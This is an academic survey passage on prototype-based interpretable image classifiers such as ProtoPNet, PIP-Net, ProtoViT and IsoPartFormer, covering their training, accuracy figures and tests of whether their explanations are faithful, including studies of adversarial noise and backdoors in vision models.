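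Suppose there are two species, A and B, with one prototype each. In a new photograph, the closest patch to A's prototype has $d^2 = 0.5$ and the closest patch to B's has $d^2 = 4$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the similarities are $\log(1.5/0.5) = 1.10$ and $\log(5/4) = 0.22$. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, which gives

$$S^A = 1.10 - 0.5 \times 0.22 = 0.99, \qquad S^B = 0.22 - 0.5 \times 1.10 = -0.33 .$$

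Softmax turns these logits into a probability of 79% for species A.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.5 to a head prototype of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.4 to a wing prototype. To show where each match lies, they enlarge the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draw a box around the top 5% of values. This assumes that each location in the feature map describes the corresponding location in the photograph, which later researchers dispute.

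### Training, projection and pruning

Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer's weights stay at 1 and −0.5 while gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss is the usual classification loss plus $\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$, where

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p_j \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Sep} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p_j \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

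Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the correct class of image $i$, and $z$ runs over the feature vectors of that image. The cluster cost, Clst, is low when each image has at least one patch close to a prototype of the correct class. The separation cost, Sep, is low when all patches are far from the prototypes of other classes. If the smallest squared distance from any patch of a crow image is 0.3 to a crow prototype and 2 to a prototype of another species, the image adds 0.3 to the sum in Clst and −2 to the sum in Sep. Neither cost requires the prototypes of a class to describe different parts, so several crow prototypes may all match the head.

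The second stage is projection. It replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector found in any training image of the same class. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. Under their conditions, no logit shifts in the harmful direction by more than

$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

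where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far they may move. The guarantee requires a lead of $2\Delta$. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta$ is at least $10 \log 2 = 6.9$, so the theorem covers only predictions with a lead of about 14 or more. It also assumes weights of 0 between a prototype and the other classes, where training starts from −0.5. It is better read as a reason to expect little damage than as a practical guarantee.

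The third stage fits only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a crow because it does not look like a gull". Finally, Chen and colleagues prune prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several different classes, because such prototypes usually show background.

Projection justifies the phrase "this looks like that". Before projection, a prototype is a vector produced by gradient descent, and it may not correspond to any picture. An earlier network by some of the same researchers used a second network to draw a picture from each prototype, but the drawings were unrealistic for natural photographs. After projection, the prototype is exactly the feature vector of a known patch, so the photograph shows something the network uses in its computation. The similarity score then compares the feature vectors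 of two real patches, but patches with similar vectors may not look similar to a person.

ProtoPNet's accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird was close to that of ordinary networks. It reached 78.0% with a VGG-19 backbone, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary VGG-19, and 79.2% with ResNet-34, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary ResNet-34. Across six backbones, its accuracy was at most 3.5 points below the ordinary network's. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%. The combined score is still a weighted sum of similarities, but it has three times as many terms.

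### Shared prototypes and prototypes made of several patches

Giving each class its own prototypes is wasteful when classes share features, such as the yellow feathers of the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces ProtoPool, in which all classes draw on one pool of prototypes. On CUB-200 the pool holds 202 prototypes, about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet uses.

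Each class has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with equal probabilities for every prototype in the pool. During training, the Gumbel-Softmax function adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually concentrates nearly all of each slot's probability on one prototype. An extra loss term penalises assigning the same prototype to two slots in one class.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting the average similarity over all locations from the maximum. A prototype that matches blue sky everywhere, with a maximum and average of 6, scores 0. One that matches only a striped wing, with a maximum of 6.1 and an average of 0.5, scores 5.6. This favours small, distinctive features over uniform backgrounds.

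With a ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 79.5% for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes. ProtoPool's best single model reached 85.5%, but part of that lead probably comes from pretraining, because it used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while most competing models were pretrained on ImageNet.

ProtoViT adapts ProtoPNet to vision transformers. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes each prototype as a set of up to four vectors instead of one. A greedy search matches these vectors with the most similar patch tokens of the new image, so a prototype can cover an irregular area such as a long tail. The score is the sum of the cosine similarities of the matched pairs, which ranges from −4 to 4 for a prototype with four vectors. ProtoViT keeps ProtoPNet's projection step.

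### Patches that are close in feature space but look different

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. Otherwise, a user has to understand the feature vectors, which come from an opaque backbone, to know why the network matched two patches. Hoffmann and colleagues tested on CUB-200 whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

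To test whether patches that look different can count as similar, the researchers added noise to correctly classified photographs. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. They optimised it to lower a prototype's similarity at its original location and raise it somewhere else. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach better than the head, although the predicted species stayed the same. On 200 test images, they could move the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary other place in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

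Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts in a picture, to test whether a network would treat patches that look the same as different. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest unchanged, as might happen when images come from two sources. The resulting networks classified 80 to 82% of test images correctly when the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45 to 50% of the original test images. When they removed the compression from a test image, its similarity to its leading prototype often dropped sharply, though the bird looked the same.

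The JPEG experiment is the stronger of the two. The first experiment mainly shows that prototypes share a known weakness of the backbone, since noise designed by an attacker can fool almost any deep network, and the same ProtoPNets classified no images correctly when the noise targeted the label. In the JPEG experiment, nobody attacked the network. It had learned a shortcut, like the water behind the pelican. The water would at least be visible in a heatmap, but this explanation showed two similar heads, with no sign that compression artefacts had contributed to the match.

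Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution about prototypes but don't reject them. They tried two remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut the success rate of the noise attack to 34% for the ResNet-18 and 27% for the ResNet-34, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, made the similarities much less erratic and brought accuracy on the original test images to between 76 and 78%. This second remedy takes little effort, but it works only for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of.

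*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) has the same limit. It supplements each ProtoPNet prototype with an explanation of why the network scores a patch as similar to it. The method changes properties of the image, such as its colours, and measures the effect on the similarity score. It could show that a match depends more on hue than on shape, but it would reveal the role of compression only if it tested compression.

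Baniecki and Biecek took the objection further by attacking projection. They took a ProtoViT for bird species and replaced each prototype with the nearest feature vector from photographs of cars. The altered network still classified birds with 85% accuracy, and its explanations matched parts of birds with parts of cars. This would not happen by accident, since ordinary projection uses images of the right species. But the result shows that the last layer works equally well with any patch whose vector is close enough, whatever it looks like. High accuracy after projection is therefore not evidence that the displayed patches resemble the bird. A user might not have noticed anything wrong if the patches had come from other birds instead of cars.

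Hoffmann and colleagues expect such faults to be more dangerous in medicine, where a mismatch is harder to see than in a picture of a bird. Few studies there check for them. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, examined 101 core papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

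### PIP-Net: learning which patches belong together

ProtoPNet learns its prototypes mainly from class labels, so its training doesn't reward a prototype for meaning the same thing to a person each time. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by learning the prototypes with self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves rather than from labels.

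PIP-Net uses each feature in the backbone's feature map as a prototype, instead of separate prototype vectors. A softmax over the features at each location turns them into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which pushes each patch to belong to a single prototype. As in ProtoPNet, a prototype's score is its highest value over all locations.

PIP-Net first trains without labels, on pairs of versions of the same image that differ in colour and geometry. If $z'$ and $z''$ are the shares for the same patch in the two versions, the alignment loss is $-\log(z'\cdot z'')$. With two prototypes, shares of $(0.9, 0.1)$ in both versions give a product of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the second version has $(0.1, 0.9)$ instead, the product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. The network therefore learns to assign a patch to the same prototype even when the lighting changes. Assigning every patch to one prototype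 would also satisfy this loss, so a second term requires each prototype to appear in every batch of images.

The class labels are used afterwards. The last layer has no negative weights, and its training favours having few positive ones, so a class score adds up a small number of points, given only for features that are present.

PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on CUB-200 with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone. It also scored far higher on purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same annotated body part. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists a purity on training images of 0.92 for PIP-Net, 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.35 for ProtoPool.

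These figures somewhat overstate PIP-Net's advantage, because it uses a feature map of 28 by 28 locations, while most other models use 7 by 7. When Janusz and colleagues gave it a standard map and trained only the last stage of its backbone, its purity fell to 0.35. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the original advantage came from the finer grid. PIP-Net's purity also depends on the backbone, and is 0.63 with a ResNet-50.

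PIP-Net also drops projection. For each prototype, it displays the training patches with the highest scores. These patches are chosen after training, and the model does not use them to classify images. PIP-Net's prototypes are more consistent, but it loses ProtoPNet's guarantee that the displayed patches are part of the model.

Self-supervision also doesn't protect PIP-Net against an attacker who controls its training. Baniecki and Biecek trained a PIP-Net to recognise malignant skin lesions and planted a backdoor, so that adding a small pattern to an image switches the prediction from benign to malignant. In a simple version of the attack, one prototype highlighted the pattern, revealing the attack. In two refined versions, the network either kept its original explanation despite the new prediction or produced a different explanation that drew attention away from the pattern. Users therefore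 can't rely on the displayed prototypes to reveal tampering.

### Prototypes for frozen backbones

Recent systems often leave a strong pretrained backbone unchanged and look for prototypes in its features. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, cluster the features of large general-purpose vision models to find distinct parts for each class, because earlier networks tend to learn several prototypes for the same part.

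ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, first learns a codebook without using labels. The codebook is a fixed list of vectors chosen so that every feature vector in the training images lies near one of them. A new last layer, similar to PIP-Net's, then computes how well each location matches each codebook vector, takes the maximum over locations and adds up the results with non-negative weights.

Since the backbone stays frozen, ProtoQuant loses little accuracy, and it also works on ImageNet. There it reached 77.9% with a ResNet-50, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. The CUB-200 figures of the models with a published ordinary counterpart are as follows, in percent:

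| Model | Backbone | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3 | 88.4 |
| ProtoViT | DeiT-Small (transformer) | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small (transformer) | 86.9 | 86.9 |

But ProtoQuant's accuracy depends on long explanations. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten most heavily weighted codes for each species, accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%, which is the fairer figure for a model that people are supposed to read. ProtoQuant's purity is 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's. The training loss pulls each code towards the average of the patches assigned to it, so a code lies near real patches but, unlike a projected prototype, isn't identical to one. Janusz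 and colleagues nevertheless describe the codes as grounded in the training data.

### ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions

Comparing published figures is difficult because the models differ in backbone, pretraining and grid size. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, counts the lack of standard evaluation among the field's open problems. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 map, and assessed them with 22 metrics from their software library, QuanProto. They used four datasets:

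| Dataset | Task | ProtoPNet (%) | ProtoPool (%) | PIP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 200 bird species | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Cars196 | 196 car models | 82.6 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| NICO | 10 animals, with new backgrounds at test time | 90.0 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| AWA2 | 49 visible attributes of animals | 43.9 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four. It was also the most stable when Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of the test images and added noise, blur and JPEG compression. This is partly expected, since PIP-Net's alignment loss trains it to ignore such changes, but the result does show that self-supervision reduces the kind of instability that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The prototypes of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool lay close together in feature space and often responded at the same places, which suggests that they captured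 general colours and shapes more than separate body parts.

The number of active prototypes, meaning those that reached at least a tenth of the highest similarity, also differed greatly. An average bird photograph activated 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes, compared with 168 of ProtoPool's 205 and 68 of the 858 that PIP-Net used. ProtoPNet's count makes its explanation look longer than it is, because more than 99% of its last-layer weights were zero and only about 14 prototypes influenced each species' logit.

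Pruning removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's prototypes on CUB-200 and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%. Schlinge and colleagues infer that background prototypes contribute to the classification, but the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, and pruning made practically no difference on NICO. There is stronger evidence that pruning doesn't reliably remove the background prototypes it is meant to remove, because the pruned network's prototypes overlapped with the background about as much as before.

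None of the three models had prototypes that consistently matched one body part. A prototype usually seemed to stand for a clear feature in a single photograph, but it covered several different parts across the test set. PIP-Net did only slightly better than the others on this metric, despite its purity of 0.92. Purity is measured on only the ten best matches of each prototype, whereas this metric also includes weaker matches from across the test set.

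Schlinge and colleagues report that ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5 to 10 points below their original accuracies in this comparison. PIP-Net scored 8 points below, which they attribute mainly to its coarser map. On birds, ProtoPool scored 13 points below what Rymarczyk and colleagues reported with a smaller network, ResNet-34. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of how these designs behave under ordinary training, but weaker evidence of what each can achieve.

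### Splitting mixed prototypes by hand

If a prototype mixes two features, a user can try to separate them with YoursProtoP, a tool that Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues built on PIP-Net (*Personalized Interpretability*, 2025). The user sorts the patches that match the prototype most strongly into two groups, such as heads and wings. The tool copies the prototype and its last-layer weights, then trains one copy to respond to the first group and the other to the second, while the rest of the network stays frozen. Finally, it refits the last-layer weights of the two copies.

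An automatic search finds the prototypes that most need splitting by looking for patches that form separate clusters in feature space. On CUB-200, splitting the ten most mixed prototypes along these clusters raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. On FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-drawn birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so the method is better suited to repairing a few prototypes than to rebuilding all of them.

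Michalski and colleagues also asked 54 people to use the tool, 18 for each of three datasets. Those who worked on birds judged 92% of the selected prototypes to be inconsistent and rated 88% of the split ones as more consistent than before. They took about six minutes to work through the ten prototypes. The study did not compare these splits with arbitrary ones, so participants may have rated them highly partly because they had just sorted the patches themselves.

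Participants agreed with one another on only 50% of the labels for photographs of cats and dogs, compared with 89% for birds. Michalski and colleagues suspect that many of the pet prototypes mixed more than two features. The low agreement also complicates Hoffmann and colleagues' criterion, which compares the network's measure of similarity with a person's judgement, because people may not share a single judgement about some patches.

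## Whether a prototype's evidence comes from the highlighted part

A ProtoPNet explanation shows two patches that are supposed to match and implies that the similarity score came from the boxed patch. Chen and colleagues write that their explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) likewise calls them "the actual computations of the model".

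Anyone can reproduce a ProtoPNet logit by multiplying each similarity score by its weight and adding the results. ProtoPNet draws the box on the photograph afterwards, by enlarging the 7 by 7 similarity map. The network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, so shuffling the 49 locations of the feature map would leave every logit unchanged but move the boxes to other parts of the photograph.

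The box is also much smaller than the area that can affect the score. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) report that in most backbones used for such networks, a feature vector can depend on every pixel of the image. The lowest average was about 70% of the pixels, for VGG-19. These figures are upper limits, because some of those pixels may have little effect in practice, so experiments are needed to measure how much the surroundings matter.

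### Boxes that miss the evidence

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) ran a deletion test on single prototypes. They blackened the pixels that a map ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and measured the average fraction of the similarity score that remained. They compared the enlarged maps with random maps and with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that traces the similarity score back to the pixels.

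For a ProtoPNet trained on cropped bird photographs, 0.39 of the score remained with the enlarged maps, 0.31 with PRP and 0.77 with random maps. The boxes were imprecise but still useful. The enlarged maps did much worse for ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and used uncropped photographs. They left 0.98 of the score, compared with 0.99 for random maps and 0.78 for PRP.

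A misplaced box can make a sound model look biased. With the enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background instead of a bird, compared with 0.5% with PRP. Schlinge and colleagues chose PRP for their comparison of prototype networks partly because of these findings. But PRP is a post-hoc method, so a model that is interpretable by design now needs one to show where its evidence lies.

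### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the box directly. They left the pixels inside it unchanged and adjusted those outside, in 40 small steps, to lower the score of the best-matching prototype. If the score came only from the box, it would not move. On CUB-200 with a ResNet-34 backbone, they found the following, in percent:

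| Model | Fall in prototype score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| TesNet (a ProtoPNet variant) | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPNet, retrained as described below | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

The fall in the score is the relevant measure, because accuracy can drop even if each prototype relies only on the pixels in its own box. Pixels outside one prototype's box may lie inside another's. With a VGG-16 backbone, whose feature vectors depend on a smaller area of the image, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0%.

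To reduce the problem, Sacha and colleagues passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked. An extra loss term penalised differences between the similarity maps from the two passes. They also covered random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. Together, the two measures reduced the drop in the score to 1.7%. The random rectangles alone reduced it to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%, without the second pass, which makes training 40% longer.

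Like Hoffmann and colleagues' noise attack, these changes were optimised to do damage. They show that the area around the highlighted part can alter a prototype's score, but not how much it contributes to the score in an ordinary photograph. The remedy makes the network less sensitive to that area but doesn't remove its influence. Carmichael and colleagues' own model, PixPNet, guarantees that the evidence comes from the highlighted part. Like BagNet, it limits how much of the image each feature vector can depend on, and it highlights exactly that area.

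### Encoding each region alone

Limiting the filters doesn't help in a vision transformer, where attention connects all patches in every layer. The work on metonymy showed that the tokens of one bird part also describe other parts, but not whether prototype classifiers depend on that extra information. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tests this by encoding each explained region separately, with all other patch tokens deleted before the first layer. The region's tokens can then exchange information only with one another and with extra tokens such as the classification token. The model then classifies the image by its usual rule.

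They ran the test on each trained model as it was, then retrained the last four layers and the classifier head under isolation. The accuracies on CUB-200, in percent, were:

| Model | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
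| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

ProtoPFormer is another prototype network for transformers, and PDiscoFormer learns a fixed set of object parts. SOP (Sum-of-Parts) already encodes groups of patches separately and adds their scores, which is why it lost little.

ProtoViT's accuracy fell almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Its highlighted regions cover only 16% of the image on average, so isolating them removes most of the bird. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave it larger regions that together cover the bird, its accuracy after retraining rose to 44.8%. The small regions therefore explain part of the drop, but accuracy was still 38 points below the original.

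### Whether the isolated input is merely unfamiliar

These models were trained only on whole images, so their accuracy might fall because a wing shown alone is an unfamiliar input, just as a blanked-out region can distort the result of a deletion test. Tomczyk and colleagues offer several controls, some of which address this objection better than others.

Encoding the whole image as a single "isolated" region reproduced the original accuracy of most models. This rules out a fault in the procedure but doesn't test how the models handle fragments, since the input was still a whole image. Splitting the image into more and more regions steadily lowered accuracy, as did splitting it into compact chunks unrelated to the model's own regions. The model of Zhu and colleagues fell to 64.3% with five such chunks. These results fit both explanations, because any fragment is unfamiliar to the model and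 any split blocks the exchange of information between regions.

Retraining is more informative because it lets the model adapt to fragments. PDiscoFormer regained all but 3.7 of the 33 points of accuracy it had lost, so most of the initial drop doesn't show that it needs information from other regions. ProtoPNet stayed 29 points below its original accuracy. Retraining only the last layers might not be enough, so Tomczyk and colleagues also retrained all twelve layers of Zhu and colleagues' model. Its accuracy was 76.8%, lower than the 80.3% from retraining four layers, because the model began to overfit.

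Even so, retraining produces a different model, so the result shows how well a design can work with isolated regions, not how much the original model relied on leakage. Tomczyk and colleagues accept this limit and warn against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that depends on leakage.

### Evidence that survives the removal of its part

The second test keeps the original weights and attention and changes the pixels instead. Let $e_n$ be the evidence that a model credits to region $n$ in the full image. Let $a_n$ be the evidence it credits to that region when every other region is removed, and $r_n$ the evidence it still credits to the region when only that region is removed. Tomczyk and colleagues compute

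$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n - e_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}, \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |r_n|}{\sum_n |e_n|}.$$

Suppose a model attributes 10 units of evidence to a wing. If that evidence changes to 6 units when everything except the wing is hidden, conflation is 40%. If 8 units remain when only the wing is hidden, retained evidence is 80%. Both percentages would be near zero if the evidence came from the wing alone.

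When the removed pixels were set to the average colour, ProtoPNet had 49% conflation and 84% retained evidence. PDiscoFormer had 43% conflation and 66% retained evidence, and Zhu and colleagues' model had 21% and 86%. Tomczyk and colleagues also tried replacing the pixels with blur and noise. Across the five part and prototype models and all three replacements, conflation ranged from 8% to 52% and retained evidence from 62% to 108%.

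Retained evidence better answers the objection about unfamiliar input, because removing one region leaves most of the photograph intact. An unfamiliar patch would also be more likely to lower a wing's score than to keep it at 80%. However, the measure doesn't completely isolate leakage. ProtoViT retained 83% of a region's evidence when the region was removed, but its scores also changed by only 10% when everything else was removed. This suggests either that the same evidence is available both inside and outside the region or that the similarity score stays fairly high whatever the image contains.

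### IsoPartFormer: separate parts and explicit pairs

Tomczyk and colleagues also built a classifier that passes the isolation test by construction. IsoPartFormer makes a prediction in four steps:

1. A frozen backbone separates the object from the background, and a small network divides it into up to six parts. Neither step uses part annotations.
2. Each part passes through a vision transformer alone. The model averages its patch tokens into one vector $f_k$.
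3. For each pair of parts, the model runs the tokens of both through the last few layers together and averages them into a vector $f_{uv}$.
4. It compares each vector with a learned prototype for that part or pair in each class $c$ and adds up the results.

The logit is

$$S^c = \sum_k s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big) + \sum_{(u,v)} \frac{s'}{m}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big)$$

where $P_{ck}$ and $Q_{c,uv}$ are the prototypes, $w_k$ is the share of the object that part $k$ covers, $m$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. No term can be positive, because a cosine is at most 1, so the explanation shows how much each term favours the predicted class over its closest rivals.

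In one example, a bird has two parts, a body covering 60% of it and a head covering 40%, and both scales are 10. For species A, the cosines are 0.9 for the body, 0.7 for the head and 0.8 for the pair. The terms are $-0.6$, $-1.2$ and $-2.0$, so the logit is $-3.8$. For species B, cosines of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 give terms of $-1.2$, $-2.4$ and $-3.0$, so the logit is $-6.6$. Species A's logit is 2.8 higher, with 0.6 of the difference from the body, 1.2 from the head and 1.0 from the pair.

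The pair terms are meant to restore information that parts provide only in combination. They raised accuracy on CUB-200 from 90.8% to 91.9%, but blocking attention between the two parts of each pair made no difference in a control experiment. The gain therefore comes from comparing the joint appearance of two parts with a prototype, and the model doesn't seem to need any exchange of information between the parts.

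The 91.9% is for a backbone with over a billion parameters. The same model with unrestricted attention reached 92.6%, so isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. With a backbone the same size as Zhu and colleagues', IsoPartFormer reached 90.7%, compared with their 89.2%. Averaged over 11 datasets, though, this smaller IsoPartFormer reached 93.0% and their original model 93.7%.

### How well its explanations predict the effect of removal

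Tomczyk and colleagues removed each part in turn and compared the effect with the contribution the model had attributed to that part. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other models, including 0.17 for ProtoPNet and 0.11 for ProtoViT.

The high correlation follows largely from the design. The researchers deleted the part's tokens, which removes its terms from the sum and leaves the others unchanged except for a rescaling of the pair terms. The correlation is below 1 mainly because the explanation assigns each part half of every pair term it belongs to, while deleting the part removes the whole term. When the researchers replaced the part's pixels instead, the correlation was 0.90.

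Tomczyk and colleagues devised the isolation test and also built IsoPartFormer, the model that does best on it, and IsoPartFormer's conflation is zero by definition. They took some care to be fair to the other models, for instance by retraining each with both its own training scheme and theirs and keeping the better result. Still, the most convincing comparison is between IsoPartFormer and a version of it with unrestricted attention, because it doesn't depend on how they handled anyone else's model. The two versions have the same parts, prototypes and losses, but the unrestricted one had a correlation of only 0.31 when pixels were replaced, and it retained 86% of a part's evidence without the part, compared with 6% for IsoPartFormer.

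Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird in an image with the same part from a similar species. In the unrestricted version of the model, the new part still favoured the original species in 86% of cases, because its tokens contained information from the rest of the bird. In the isolated version, this happened in 3% of cases.

### The step that still sees the whole image

The guarantee applies only once the parts are fixed, and the network that finds them uses the whole image. When the model had to find the parts again after each removal, the correlation dropped from 0.93 to 0.62, partly because the crop around the bird often moved. The shapes of the parts don't seem to encode the species. When all the pixels in the parts were set to the average colour, the part terms identified 0.7% of birds, about as many as guessing would.

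The background can still affect the result. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced each image's background with one from another photograph and reran the whole system, the prediction changed for 21.5% of images, compared with 18.5% for the unrestricted version. The water behind a pelican could mislead such a classifier if it changes where the system draws the bird's outline. The explanation would correctly describe the parts the classifier received, but not why it received them.

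### A pilot study with 33 people

Tomczyk and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. In one task, 33 participants saw four explanations for the same photograph, each arguing for a different species, and picked the one they thought was for the correct species. They were right in 43.4% of trials with IsoPartFormer, 40.4% with Grad-CAM, 39.4% with ProtoViT and 25.3% with PDiscoFormer. Guessing would give 25%. IsoPartFormer's advantage was statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02, without correction for multiple comparisons); the p-value for the comparison with Grad-CAM was 0.81.

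Participants' choices matched the model's prediction in 51.5% of trials with IsoPartFormer and 38.4% with Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM did better in a second task, where participants judged from one explanation whether the model was right. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on right and wrong predictions, was 64.6% with Grad-CAM and 53.4% with IsoPartFormer, compared with 50% for guessing. With 99 trials per method in each task, the study is too small to settle which explanation is more useful, and a larger one is under way.

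## NeSyFOLD, NeSyViT and ProtoTree, which classify by if-then rules

A rule such as "if there is a bed, the picture shows a bedroom" is easy to read and check, but a computer can't apply it directly to pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a condition like "the red value in row 112, column 80 is above 0.6" is meaningless to a person. Moving the camera slightly puts the same bed on different pixels, and switching on a lamp changes nearly all the values. Rule-based systems therefore first turn the picture into a list of predicates, statements that are either true or false, and build rules from those. NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT take their predicates from units inside a network, while ProtoTree takes them from similarity to prototypes.

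### NeSyFOLD: rules over a network's filters

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replaced everything after the last convolutional layer of a trained VGG-16 with a list of rules. They proceed in four steps:

1. They run every training image through the network and reduce each filter's feature map to one number, the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. They set a threshold for each filter at 0.6 times the mean of these numbers plus 0.7 times their standard deviation. A filter with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 gets a threshold of 8.8. It counts as 1 (on) for images above the threshold and as 0 (off) for the rest.
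3. They give the resulting table of zeros and ones, with the class of each image, to a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M.
4. They name the filters that appear in the rules.

FOLD-SE-M looks for conditions that hold for many images of one class and few images of the others. If a rule still covers images of other classes, the algorithm learns an exception to exclude them. For example, an animal flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin. A NeSyFOLD rule might assign the label "bathroom" if filter 54 is on, filter 3 is off and a certain exception doesn't apply. To classify an image, the system checks the rules in order and uses the first one that applies.

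To name each filter, Padalkar and colleagues use segmentation masks, in which annotators have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. They take the ten images that activate the filter most strongly and score each object by how much of the highlighted area it covers. The label includes every object whose score is within a chosen margin of the top score. For example, a filter with scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers gets the label "cabinets1 door1".

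The tests used photographs of rooms and German traffic signs. Fidelity is the share of test images that the rules and the original network label the same way. The last column gives the total number of conditions across all the rules.

| Task | Original accuracy (%) | Rule accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97 | 92 | 93 | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94 | 84 | 85 | 49 |
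| 5 kinds of room | 85 | 64 | 67 | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70 | 42 | 46 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 | 75 | 418 |

The rules lose accuracy because each threshold discards how strongly a filter responded, and more classes generally require more filters. The kind of image also matters, since the rules did much better on 43 kinds of sign than on ten kinds of room. Padalkar and colleagues suggest this is because rooms have fewer distinct edges for the filters to detect.

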